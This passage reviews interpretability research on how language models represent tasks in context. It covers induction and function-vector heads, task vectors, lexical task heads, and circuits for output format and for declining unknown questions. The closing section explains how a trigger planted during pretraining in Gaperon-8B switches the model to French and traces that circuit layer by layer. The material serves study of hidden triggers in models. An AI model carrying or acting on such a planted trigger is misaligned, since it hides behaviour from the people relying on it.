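*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), an influential earlier paper, attributed most in-context learning to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find induction heads, they repeated a sequence of random tokens and measured how strongly each head attended to the token that followed the earlier occurrence. They identified function-vector heads using Todd's ranking.

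In seven of the models, no head scored in the top 2% on both the induction and function-vector measures. In the rest, the two top groups overlapped by only 5 to 15%. The scores were still correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector measure.

This correlation had confounded earlier ablation studies. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads regardless of overlap, accuracy with ten demonstrations fell more than when they removed random heads. But when they kept the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads in models above 1 billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects widened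 with model size. The comparison favored function-vector heads because they are ranked by their effect on answers to prompts with demonstrations. The researchers reduced this bias by testing on tasks they had not used for the ranking.

The older account was also based on a different measure, how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models got larger. Predicting a text better as it goes on and picking up a task from ten examples are different abilities, though researchers have called both "in-context learning".

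The two kinds of head also appear at different times in training. In seven models from the Pythia family, which has public checkpoints from throughout training, induction heads emerged abruptly around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads emerged around step 16,000 and kept getting stronger until the end. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which then declined, but no head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

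Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations. Models may use induction only until they develop something better, though this does not explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. Alternatively, the heads in transition may perform both functions at once, which makes their induction harder to detect. In that case pure function-vector heads should matter less, but removing them hurt accuracy badly.

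A later finding weakens the case that induction heads are a stepping stone to function-vector heads. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three models with about 1 billion parameters and found that induction appeared early but that the heads performing it changed substantially during the rest of training. Heads therefore often lose the induction pattern, so a falling induction score does not by itself show that a head is turning into something more advanced. A direct test would be to suppress induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still form.

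### Finding the labels and choosing between them

Yang and colleagues, whose ablations separated recognition heads from learning heads, found both by looking at what each head writes. A transformer has an output vector u for every word in its vocabulary, and a word's score is the dot product of u with the final state. For a head with output a, the recognition score is the length of the part of a that lies in the space spanned by the labels' output vectors, such as those for "positive" and "negative". The learning score measures how far the head favors the right label over the wrong ones:

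learning score = average of a · (u(correct) − u(wrong)) over the wrong labels ÷ recognition score

Recognition heads attend more to the labels in the demonstrations, while learning heads attend more to the query. When the researchers scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts, so that the model had no mapping to learn, ablating the learning heads barely affected performance, but ablating the recognition heads still severely reduced it. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens, ablating the heads that had recognized the original labels had little effect.

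Induction heads mostly serve recognition. On average, the top 10% of induction heads rank within about the top 20% of recognition heads but only within the top 50% of learning heads. This makes sense in classification, where copying earlier labels shows which answers are allowed. When Yang and colleagues used the heads' outputs as task vectors, those from recognition heads restored most of the accuracy that classification loses without demonstrations. Vectors from learning heads worked better for writing film reviews with a requested sentiment, a task with no fixed set of answers.

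Both scores measure only a head's direct contribution to the label words. A head could score low on both and still be essential if its output affects the answer only after later layers process it, as with the antonym vector that decoded to words like "negate".

Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026), in *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, made a similar split within a single vector:

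task vector = recognition part + learning part + remainder

The recognition part lies along the sum of the labels' output vectors. The learning part lies along the correct label's output vector minus the average of the others. Any vector can be split along two chosen directions, so the split matters only if the parts behave differently, which they did in two tasks with two labels each. Adding only the recognition part changed how likely the model was to output a label rather than any other word, but barely changed the balance between the labels. Adding only the learning part changed that balance and also how likely the model was to output a label at all.

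The researchers then searched for the best strength for each part. This improved accuracy on new examples in all 16 combinations of model, task and vector source that they tested. Adjusting the vector along random directions often helped too. The recognition and learning directions had a clear advantage over random ones when the vector came from a written instruction, but a smaller one when it came from demonstrations.

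Such a vector may need to contain very little. In one of the largest gains, with a vector from an instruction to classify film reviews, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 0.4% to 84.2% when Horiba and colleagues adjusted the two strengths in layer 32, the model's last. No later head can use a vector inserted there, so the vector can only shift each word's score by roughly the same amount for every review. The model's state must already have distinguished positive reviews from negative ones, and the vector mainly made the model answer with one of the labels.

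### What later layers do with the vector

To follow a task vector through the network, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, trained one. They froze the model, added a vector θ to a hidden state, and adjusted θ by gradient descent to minimize:

−log P(correct answer | query, θ)

In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the learned vectors averaged 83% accuracy over seven tasks. Vectors extracted from hidden states reached 38%, function vectors 37%, and ordinary prompts with eight demonstrations just under 80%. Because the learned vectors outperform the demonstrations, they are not copies of what the model forms when it reads those demonstrations, so these results are weak evidence about the model's own task vectors. But the learned vectors produce a strong signal that researchers can trace through the model.

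That path runs mainly through attention heads. A head that attends to the position with the added vector multiplies it by its value and output matrices and writes the result back to the residual stream:

contribution of the head = attention weight × W(output) W(value) θ

The researchers summed these transformed versions of θ across all later heads, without the attention weights, and inserted the sum in place of θ. This recovered much of the gain in accuracy, while a similar reconstruction from the MLPs recovered much less. Ablating the 10% of heads that relied most on the vector hurt performance far more than ablating a random 10%. These heads were concentrated just after the layer of insertion and in the final layers.

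Together, the later layers act on the vector θ almost like a single matrix W, changing the final state by roughly Wθ. Any such matrix splits into a rotation and a stretch. Vectors trained for early layers decode to unrelated tokens, but after the rotation they decode to words from the task. Vectors trained for late layers already point toward the answer words and mostly get stretched. This qualifies the earlier finding that function vectors stop working in late layers. A vector can work there, but it must already point toward the answer words because too few layers remain to rotate it.

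The matrix account is seriously limited because it comes from sentiment classification, where shifting every final state by the same Wθ is enough to make "positive" and "negative" the likely answers. For antonyms, the shift has to depend on the query. In a further test, a vector trained for judging whether one sentence follows from another scored 46% on a second dataset of the same kind, which shares its labels, and at most 1.3% on five other tasks. But the second dataset has only two possible answers, so 46% is no better than guessing. The vector seems to have transferred the labels without the ability to choose between them.

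Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied a task in which the answer depends on the query. The demonstrations are triples of arbitrary words that follow either the pattern ABA, such as "lamp, river, lamp", or ABB, such as "lamp, river, river", and the model has to complete a new triple. Earlier work had found three groups of heads that carry out this task. Abstraction heads turn the words into variables, a more abstract kind of induction head applies the pattern to those variables, and retrieval heads fetch the right word.

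A function vector for ABA raised Gemma 2 2B's accuracy without demonstrations from 1% to 86%. Accuracy with the same vector was only 13% when nine retrieval heads were ablated, but still 65% when the abstract induction heads were ablated. For ABB, ablating the abstract induction heads made no difference. The vector can therefore replace much of the induction stage, but it does not contain the answer, which the retrieval heads still have to find in the prompt. The experiment used the vector at 25 times its normal strength, so it shows what these heads can do with a very strong signal.

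Wessel also found that largely the same heads contributed with one demonstration as with ten, but the contribution of individual heads grew up to eightfold. More demonstrations mostly strengthened the input to a circuit that already existed in the weights. This agrees with Nadaf's finding that task vectors work best for tasks the model can already do.

### How task vectors emerge in training

Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained a small transformer on an artificial problem with four hidden tasks. Each input was a list of 16 numbers, and the output was a weighted sum of four of them plus noise, with the task determining which four. A model that identifies the task needs to estimate only four weights from the demonstrations instead of 16.

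At first the model's internal states for the four tasks overlapped, and it behaved as if all 16 numbers might matter. Then the states for one task separated from the rest, and the error on that task dropped abruptly. Later the other three separated, and their errors dropped too. Patching in the average state of another task raised the error sharply, but only once the model had separated the two tasks. So the model learned to represent the tasks separately at the same time as it learned to treat them differently. When the researchers trained a model on several kinds of regression that much the same method can solve, its states for them continued to overlap even though it performed well, perhaps because distinguishing them would not have changed what it should do.

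In OLMo-7B, a language model with public training checkpoints, the same two abilities also rose together, but gradually. Han and colleagues measured how well the task can be read from a state by checking which tasks the state's ten nearest neighbors belong to. They then tried to improve Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of tasks: picking out a word of a given class (such as the first noun) and performing logical operations on binary numbers.

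| Llama 3.1 8B | Word classes: task readable | Word classes: accuracy | Binary logic: task readable | Binary logic: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 68% | 25.5% | 43% | 26.2% |
| First 10 layers fine-tuned | 95% | 69.4% | 85% | 90.2% |
| Last 10 layers fine-tuned | 68% | 33.9% | 43% | 66.3% |
| More informative prompt | 97% | 34.4% | 90% | 57.2% |

Fine-tuning the early layers helped most, as expected if those layers form the task representation. But accuracy can stay low even when the task is almost perfectly readable, as with word classes in the last row. Fine-tuning only the late layers also more than doubled accuracy on binary logic without making the task more readable, so the model had been bad at carrying out these operations as well as identifying them.

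A compact vector does not always form. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers from scratch on regression problems and looked for a state that they could copy into a prompt that had no demonstrations. In a three-layer model, they found one that worked much better than chance, though not as well as demonstrations. It appeared when each output came directly after its input, but they found no sign of it when a separator came between the two, like the arrow in Hendel and colleagues' prompts. In deeper models, the task information tended to spread over several layers.

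They could produce a strong vector by rewarding the model for it. To the usual training loss they added a second one, which measured how well the model answered a query without demonstrations after receiving a state from a chosen layer:

total loss = loss with demonstrations + loss with only the inserted state

With this change, an eight-layer model did nearly as well with the inserted state as with demonstrations, unless the chosen layer was one of the first. It also did better on some unfamiliar prompts, such as those where the task changed partway through. Without the added loss, the eight-layer model gave almost random answers when a state was inserted, but it learned from demonstrations about as well as it did with the loss. So, at least in small models, in-context learning can work without a single vector that carries the task.

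## The view that task information is spread out and depends on the prompt

Large language models form vectors that represent a task, but they may form a different one for each way of asking. The prompt "hot → cold, big → small, fast →" and the instruction "Give the opposite of fast" have the same answer. If one compact vector represents "opposite of", both prompts should produce it. Since 2025 several groups have tested this, and most found that the internal state changes with the wording, the format and the position in the text.

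### Instructions and demonstrations

*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) extended the function-vector method to written instructions, using 50 of Todd's tasks. A larger model wrote the instructions, and the researchers kept the five that worked best for each task. To find the important heads, they needed a control prompt that no longer specifies the task. Shuffling the labels does this for demonstrations. Instructions have no labels, so the researchers replaced each instruction with the instruction for another task, a passage from Wikipedia, or a string of unrelated tokens about as probable as the original.

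The resulting vectors raised accuracy without demonstrations from under 20% to over 50% in the best models. But the top heads for instructions and for demonstrations were mostly different. Of the top 20 in each group, only seven were the same in Llama 3.2 3B and only four in Llama 3.1 8B. This overlap is small but well above chance, since two random sets of 20 from the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B would share 0.4 heads on average.

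The top instruction heads also had much weaker effects than the top demonstration heads, which suggests that the model uses more heads to process instructions than demonstrations. When many heads have similar scores, small differences determine which ones rank in the top 20, which could exaggerate the mismatch between the two lists. However, the lists changed little when the researchers varied the control text or the length of the instructions.

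Davidson and colleagues then added both vectors to the same prompt, which worked better than adding either one alone in most models. This suggests that the two vectors carry different information, but in some models adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain came from a stronger intervention. They acknowledge that their method's failure to find a common representation does not prove that none exists.

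Instruction vectors worked best in models that had been through post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. Vectors taken from post-trained models worked nearly as well in three of the corresponding base models. These base models could already use the vectors but were worse at forming them from an instruction.

### Open questions and multiple choice

Opielka and colleagues found that function vectors for the same concept are nearly orthogonal across formats. They tested seven concepts, including antonyms, plurals and cause and effect, on four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They presented each concept as open-ended pairs in English, as open-ended pairs in another language and as multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors for different concepts had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 when they came from the same type of format, so the format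 determined the vector's direction far more than the concept did.

It does not follow that the concept looks different in each format. Suppose each vector is the sum of a format part and a concept part, all at right angles to one another:

v = F + C

If two concepts in the same format have a similarity of 0.90, the format part F accounts for 90% of the vector's squared length and the concept part C for 10%. Two vectors for the same concept in different formats would then have a similarity of only 0.10, even if C were identical in both. We would therefore expect nearly orthogonal vectors if the shared part were small and the format part large. Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing would be a better test.

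Opielka and colleagues also looked for heads that represent the concept regardless of format. They measured how similar each head's outputs were on every pair of prompts, then ranked the heads by how well this similarity tracked whether the two prompts shared a concept. They call the sum of the top heads' outputs a concept vector. The top 20 heads on this ranking and the top 20 for function vectors shared no heads in Llama 3.1 70B, and at most four in any of the models.

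They compared the two kinds of vector on prompts with three antonym pairs and two English-French pairs, followed by a query such as "salty". Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B gave 49% probability to the beginning of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table lists the tokens whose probability rose most with an antonym vector added.

| Format the antonym vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
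|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| French, open-ended | "su" and "dou", +31 and +27 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| English, multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

"Su" and "dou" begin the French words "sucré" and "doux", so the French function vector carried both the antonym relation and the language. The multiple-choice vector mostly carried the punctuation. The concept vectors gave the same answer each time.

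A serious weakness of concept vectors, however, is that they had almost no effect on prompts without demonstrations. They seem able to strengthen a task that the prompt already suggests but not to start one. When the researchers patched individual heads from one format into another, the heads with the largest effects were again function-vector heads and never concept-vector heads. The best head raised the probability of the right answer by 23 percentage points when patched from multiple choice into open-ended English, but by only 2 points in the other direction. Some of what function-vector heads write must therefore be useful across formats, as it would be if the vectors shared a small part that represents the concept.

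The attention heads that best represent the task separately from the input are not the ones that best control the answer, which complicates using that separation as the first test of an executive.

### A state that comes and goes

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model holds a task vector steadily from the first demonstration to the last. They used Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters and 14 simple tasks. Each demonstration had a line starting with "Q:" and a line starting with "A:". The researchers copied the state at each of these formatting tokens to the same token in a prompt without demonstrations.

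Only the state at the colon after "A", the last token before each answer, could reliably make the model perform the task. In most tasks, states from "Q", the colon after it, the line break and "A" restored almost no task performance. Yet information about the task was present throughout the prompt, since a simple probe could identify which of the 14 tasks the model was doing from any of these tokens with almost perfect accuracy. Vocabulary explains some of this accuracy, since a list of countries reveals the capitals task, but the probe still did well on tasks that share a vocabulary.

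Copying a state from "Q" to "Q" can fail either because the state lacks task information or because later layers do not use it at that position. Li and colleagues partly restored the task by moving states from the colon after "Q" to the colon after "A", so the earlier colon holds some usable task information, even if the model does not normally use it there.

For 12 of the 14 tasks, the vector at the last colon improved as the number of demonstrations increased. The exceptions were counting the colors and counting the fruits in a list of three words. The models learned to count when given 32 demonstrations, but the vectors recovered less than half of the models' accuracy. Counting may require intermediate results that a single inserted state cannot supply.

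Li and colleagues also gave the models prompts that call for a different operation on each of several words. The vector from the final colon produced the first answer but not the later ones. Usable states for the later operations formed at the commas just before their answers, although patching the commas alone did not fully restore those answers. The effects of vectors for repeating one operation on three words, or for rearranging a whole list, sometimes lasted through the entire answer.

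### Tasks with several parts

Most of these tasks are toy problems with one-word answers. *One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2026) introduces a much broader set of 3,096 tasks drawn from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and responses. A separate language model wrote at least 30 input-output pairs for each task. The researchers extracted a vector from six demonstrations, inserted it into Llama 3 8B or Qwen3 8B, and had a language model grade the answers from 0 to 10 for format and correctness.

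Vectors from the middle layers worked best, as in earlier studies, but even with these, Llama's average correctness score stayed below 3. The format scores were higher, so the vectors often conveyed what kind of answer to give but not how to find it. They did well on single-step changes. With the right vector, Llama turned "It's crucial to save water" into "Save water", just as it did with demonstrations. When asked to categorize "Banana, Pen, Shark", Llama labelled them as a fruit, a writing instrument and an animal if it had demonstrations, but with a vector it only repeated the words in different orders.

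Tikhonov and colleagues had Llama convert descriptions of cars into a structured record with fields for color, city and car model. At each step as Llama wrote the record, they replaced its current state with one from the record in a demonstration, trying every position in turn. In their example, a gray Mercedes in Vancouver, Llama wrote "gray" only when the inserted state came from just after the "color" label. The city and the car model likewise required the states that followed their own labels. The state at the arrow, where researchers usually look for a task vector, did not even produce the record's opening bracket.

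This is good evidence that the model refreshes its task state as it works through a record. It is weaker evidence that the experimenter needs to insert several vectors, because the model often continued correctly with no insertion. Once the model has written "city", that label indicates what comes next.

In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) tried a short task that depends on sentence structure. In "I do not call customer service often", the negation word is "not" and its scope, the part it negates, is "call customer service often". They extracted vectors for finding each of these from GPT-J and Qwen3 4B, and tested them on sentences that the models had handled correctly with ten demonstrations. The best vectors for finding the negation word reached about 90% accuracy in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen. Accuracy for finding the scope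 ranged from 0 to 50%, depending on the model, the kind of vector and the answer format.

The success with negation words may be weak evidence, because always answering "not" would have scored 64.7% on the full test set, slightly more than either model scored with ten demonstrations. A vector that only made the model write "not" would therefore look successful. The scope task also has a confound, because most of its answers are several words long, and Tikhonov's results suggest that one inserted state often cannot support a long answer. Yanaka and Yamamoto leave open whether the difficulty lies in extracting several words or in the concept of scope.

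### Why one vector cannot carry a two-way swap

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* gives a mathematical reason why a single vector may fall short. It concerns a simplified transformer with linear attention, which leaves out the step that turns attention scores into weights adding up to one. Such a model can treat each demonstration as an input vector x and an output vector y, and combine the demonstrations into a matrix:

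W = y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ

Here yxᵀ is the grid of numbers made by multiplying every entry of y by every entry of x. The model answers a new query by multiplying it by W. On this theory, an injected task vector acts as one demonstration whose input x̄ and output ȳ are blends of the originals, so the matrix shrinks to a single term:

W = ȳx̄ᵀ

A matrix of this form has rank one, which means that whatever the query, its output is a multiple of the same vector ȳ.

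Take the task of switching the case of a letter, as in "a → A, B → b". Ignore which letter it is, and let lowercase be (1, 0) and uppercase (0, 1). With the two demonstrations kept separate, and a semicolon marking a new row, the sum is:

W = [0 0; 1 0] + [0 1; 0 0] = [0 1; 1 0]

This matrix swaps the two entries of any vector, so lowercase becomes uppercase and uppercase becomes lowercase. The first term alone would be enough for a one-way task, since it turns lowercase into uppercase. But blending the two demonstrations equally gives x̄ = ȳ = (½, ½), and then:

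W = [¼ ¼; ¼ ¼]

Both queries now produce (¼, ¼), which favors neither case. No other blend helps, because a swap needs two outputs that point in different directions, and all outputs of a rank-one matrix lie on one line through the origin. The exceptions are copying, where x = y, and pairs where x = −y, since multiplying by −1 turns each into the other.

The researchers tested this prediction in Llama 7B with ten demonstrations. The vector columns show the accuracy with an inserted task vector.

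| Task | One way, vector | Reverse, vector | Both ways, demonstrations | Both ways, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase and uppercase | 91% | 99% | 100% | 55% |
| Singular and plural | 78% | 89% | 76% | 51% |
| Present tense and "-ing" form | 95% | 97% | 80% | 41% |
| English and French | 84% | 70% | 54% | 35% |
| Antonyms | – | – | 83% | 73% |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 100% | 98% |

With the case-switching vector, the model usually gave the right letter but guessed its case, just as the small matrix predicts.

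But the theory cannot be the whole explanation. A literal rank-one matrix could not turn 26 lowercase letters into 26 different capitals either, yet the vector did this with 91% accuracy. Something else in the model must carry the identity of the letter while the vector sets the case. The theory's account of antonyms is also doubtful, because words like "hot" and "cold" appear in similar sentences and models often give them similar vectors instead of opposite ones. A simpler explanation, in line with Nadaf's results, is that the vector triggers a routine for antonyms already in the weights.

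If one vector is too few, inserting several should work better, and it did slightly. When the researchers gave Llama 13B prompts with four demonstrations of the two-way tasks, accuracy was 67% with no insertion, 70% with one vector at the final arrow, and 73% with a different vector at every arrow.

### Heads that name the task

The best evidence for a shared representation comes from *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of why a model can do a task with one prompt and fail with another. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, accuracy on the same antonyms differed by up to a factor of four between prompts. The team includes Eric Todd and David Bau, who also worked on the original function-vector study, and is different from the team that separated recognition heads from learning heads.

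The researchers applied the logit lens to the output of each attention head and looked for words that describe the task. After "The capital city of Japan is", the output of one head in layer 16 decoded to "cities" and "towns". It did the same after "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:", which contains no word describing the task. For a task about which company makes a product, the same head's output decoded to "companies". The researchers call heads like this lexical task heads. A head qualifies if, on at least 10% of prompts, one of its top ten decoded words is on a list of words for that task.

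Across 17 tasks, an average of 73% of these heads were the same for instructions and demonstrations. The criterion is loose, and some heads may just copy a word like "city" from the instruction. But copying cannot explain the results for demonstrations, which contain only the names of countries and capitals.

Patching gave stronger evidence. The researchers recorded the heads' average outputs on one kind of prompt and inserted them, at various strengths, into bare prompts such as "Japan:". Outputs from instructions and from demonstrations had similar effects, whereas outputs from a related task, naming the country's currency, did not make the model name the capital. The heads recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. In a coding test, strengthening the heads that decode to "Python" made the model switch from JavaScript to Python 90% of the time, but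 strengthening them too much made it repeat the word "Python" instead of writing code.

According to Yang and colleagues, many failures occur because these heads are too weakly active. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of the heads, and activated them more strongly, than prompts that led to errors. In 14 of the 17 tasks, the number or strength of active heads rose with accuracy as the researchers added demonstrations. These are only correlations, but inserting stronger head outputs into failed prompts corrected some of the answers. It also increased the number of later "retrieval heads", whose outputs decode to the answer itself, that produced the correct answer.

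Other failures involve a competing task. Given "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model output "America" instead of the car's maker, Dodge. The second pair fits two tasks because North Korea is both the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile and its country. Compared with unambiguous prompts, prompts containing this pair activated the heads for "company" less and the heads for "country" more.

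### Whether the findings conflict

The two sides mostly measure different things. Davidson and colleagues ranked heads by how much they change the answer, and found largely different heads for instructions and demonstrations. Yang and colleagues selected heads whose outputs name the task, and found largely the same heads for both. In Llama 3.1 8B, the lexical task heads barely overlap with the top 20 function-vector heads, so both results can be true of the same model. Davidson and colleagues do not claim that models have no common representation, and Yang and colleagues call their shared heads a partial mechanism, so the two sides' claims do not conflict.

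Lexical task heads resemble concept-vector heads, since both stay stable when the same task is asked for in different ways, and both differ from function-vector heads. But lexical task heads can start a task from a bare prompt, at least when amplified, while concept vectors could not. This may be because the two methods found different heads, or because the researchers inserted the outputs differently. Opielka and colleagues added one summed vector at a single layer, while Yang and colleagues put each head's output back in its own place, an approach Pham and colleagues found more effective.

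It is also unclear how the shared heads relate to the format-specific ones. The shared heads might identify the task and pass it to function-vector heads, which prepare an answer in the right format. Alternatively, the two sets might work in parallel, with one backing up the other. Opielka and colleagues raise both possibilities for concept-vector heads.

An experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, which all three groups have studied, could separate these possibilities. The experimenter would insert the outputs of the shared lexical heads into a bare prompt while holding the function-vector heads at their original values. If the gain in accuracy disappeared, the lexical heads would be acting through the function-vector heads, and if it remained, they would have a separate route to the answer. The experimenter would also ablate each set of heads, alone and together, on instructions and on demonstrations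 for the same queries. If the model depends on a common representation, ablating the lexical heads should reduce accuracy with both kinds of prompt, while ablating the heads specific to demonstrations should mostly preserve accuracy with instructions. Ablating both sets together would show whether one compensates for the loss of the other.

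## The view that there are many separate switches and no central selector

The tasks examined so far mostly call for a single word, such as an antonym or a capital city. A chatbot also has to decide whether it can answer at all, which language to write in, and whether to refuse a request. Researchers have studied these broader choices one at a time and have mostly found a different mechanism for each. A mode switch is a component or direction that moves a model between two kinds of behavior. If every choice has its own switch with its own trigger, a model's response to a prompt is the combined effect of many switches, and no part of the network needs to select the task as a whole.

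This view rests on separate findings about different behaviors. No single study makes the case for it, and none of the experiments below looked for a central selector and failed to find one.

Output format is the simplest example. When asked for JSON, a standard format for structured data, the small open model Gemma 2 2B always wrapped its answer in the marks that set off a block of code. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) subtracted the output vector for the code-block marks from the one for an opening brace, and added the resulting direction to the model's late layers. Below a strength of 2.5 the model wrapped every answer, and above 3.5 it wrapped none. The JSON stayed valid and the answers stayed correct. None of 100 random directions had the same effect.

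### Declining when the answer is unknown

A model trained only to continue text will guess when it meets an unfamiliar name. Without the usual chat format, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". In a chat, it apologized and said that it could find no record of such a person. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) attributes this to a circuit that makes the model decline by default. It works roughly as follows:

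1. Features that are active in any conversation with a user activate a group of "can't answer" features, which promote an apology.
2. An unfamiliar name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group.
3. A name the model knows well, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the other two groups, and the model answers "Basketball".

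The researchers tested this by changing the features directly. When they activated the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin, the model answered that Batkin plays chess. When they inhibited the same features on the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave answers like "Underspecified".

The circuit can misfire when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the fact it is asked for. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and strongly inhibiting them made the model decline to answer. The switch seems to respond to how familiar the name is, which is only a rough guide to whether the model knows the answer.

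This account is incomplete. Most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in another model. They used sparse autoencoders trained on the base model, but the features also affected whether the chat version declined to answer, so fine-tuning had apparently reused an existing mechanism. However, Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, retested two of these features in Gemma 2 2B and found that they explain much less than the steering results suggest. Steering with the "unknown entity" feature raised the share of unknown-entity questions that the model declined from 33% to 79%, but it pushed the feature far beyond any value it normally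 takes. When Che and Li set the feature to a high but natural value, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero.

They also matched questions about known entities with questions about unknown ones and swapped the feature's value between them. Installing the "unknown" value in a known question shows how far the feature is enough to make the model decline:

share installed = rise in declining after the swap ÷ natural difference in declining between the two kinds of question

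Removing the feature is the reverse swap, and it shows how much the model depends on the feature. Che and Li ran the same test on a broader direction, the average state for known entities minus the average state for unknown ones.

| What they swapped | Share installed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, "unknown entity" feature | 12% | 7% |
| Gemma, "known entity" feature | 5% | 20% |
| Gemma, average direction | 27% | 61% |
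| Llama 3.1 8B, average direction | 89% | 7% |

In Llama, the average direction is almost sufficient to make the model decline but barely necessary, presumably because other components carry the same information. In Gemma, the direction is more necessary but not sufficient. Another test used pairs of names for the same thing, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". Accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name than with the rare one. Copying the whole state at the name recovered nearly all of this gain, while copying only the "known entity" feature recovered none. So something at that position switches the model toward a correct answer, but it is much larger than the published feature.

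Recognizing an unknown entity may also be a separate step from declining to answer. Galeone and colleagues found that a probe could perfectly separate questions about real entities from questions about invented ones from layer 5 of Gemma onward. Yet when they added the direction that best separated the two, the model made up more answers. They also found that the directions for detecting an invented entity and for declining are about 83 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.12), and that the cosine stays between 0.12 and 0.20 across four models.

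That number is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers built both directions from short, overlapping lists of typical opening words. "I" counts toward both directions and "The" counts against both, while "It" counts toward one and against the other. If the output vectors of different words all had the same length and were at right angles, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. The failed steering is better evidence that detecting and declining are separate.

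### Late corrections

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, describe a different arrangement, in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured a model's leaning just before it wrote its first word:

margin = score of the best word that begins an answer − score of the best word that begins an "I don't know"

A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. The margin was still positive for 27% of questions that had no answer or whose answer was missing from the supplied text.

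Because the residual stream is a sum, Nguyen and colleagues could split the margin into contributions from each attention head and MLP. They then trained a gate on each component to find the ones that mattered, typically about 5%. Contributions toward answering built up over the first 80% of the layers, even when the model eventually declined. The components that pushed toward declining mostly acted later and were often too weak to reverse the margin. Amplifying them up to threefold cut false answers from 30% to 20% of unanswerable questions, but also made the models decline more questions they could have answered. Even a thousandfold amplification did not eliminate false answers.

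Ablating the components that supposedly promote answering made the models answer more often, which complicates the idea of two opposing groups of components. The gates had selected components that contribute more to the margin on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. These components may therefore help the model tell the two kinds of question apart, and without them it answers indiscriminately. A small classifier that read each selected component separately was right about whether to answer 81% of the time, 12 percentage points better than the margin itself. Adding the contributions together therefore lost some of the models' information about whether a question was answerable.

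In Anthropic's account the model declines by default, while in this one it leans toward answering by default. The two accounts might still be compatible. Nguyen and colleagues measured only what each component contributes directly to the output, so an early "can't answer" feature that works through later layers would show up late. The two studies' questions also differ, since recognizing a name doesn't help when the supplied text omits the answer. But the disagreement makes it hard to claim that all language models share one default, and different training may well produce different defaults.

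### Switching languages

Language is easier to study than ignorance because anyone can see which language a model is writing. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon-8B, an English-French model whose developers planted a trigger during pretraining. When three particular Latin words, nine tokens in all, follow an English text, the model continues in French 99% of the time. The order of the words hardly matters, except that fully reversing them lowers the rate to 70%. Scrambling the tokens within and between words eliminates the effect.

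The researchers used activation patching to divide the circuit into three stages. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads gather the trigger at the last position in the prompt, and no single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers without any component adding to it. The MLP in the last layer turns it into higher scores for French words and accounts for about 62% of the total effect. Corrupting the last position at any layer disabled the trigger. This is unavoidable in the last layers, because the model reads its prediction from that position, but in the middle layers it shows that later heads could not recover the trigger from the earlier tokens.

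In layers 17 to 26, probes that reliably recognized ordinary French classified the triggered state as English. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the trigger's signal is at right angles to the model's usual direction for French. But they also found that this direction is poorly defined in the same layers, so the claim about angles is uncertain. The probes' failure does not depend on that claim. A planted trigger in one model may also work differently from how models normally pick a language, although the last layer seems to process the trigger and ordinary French in the same way.

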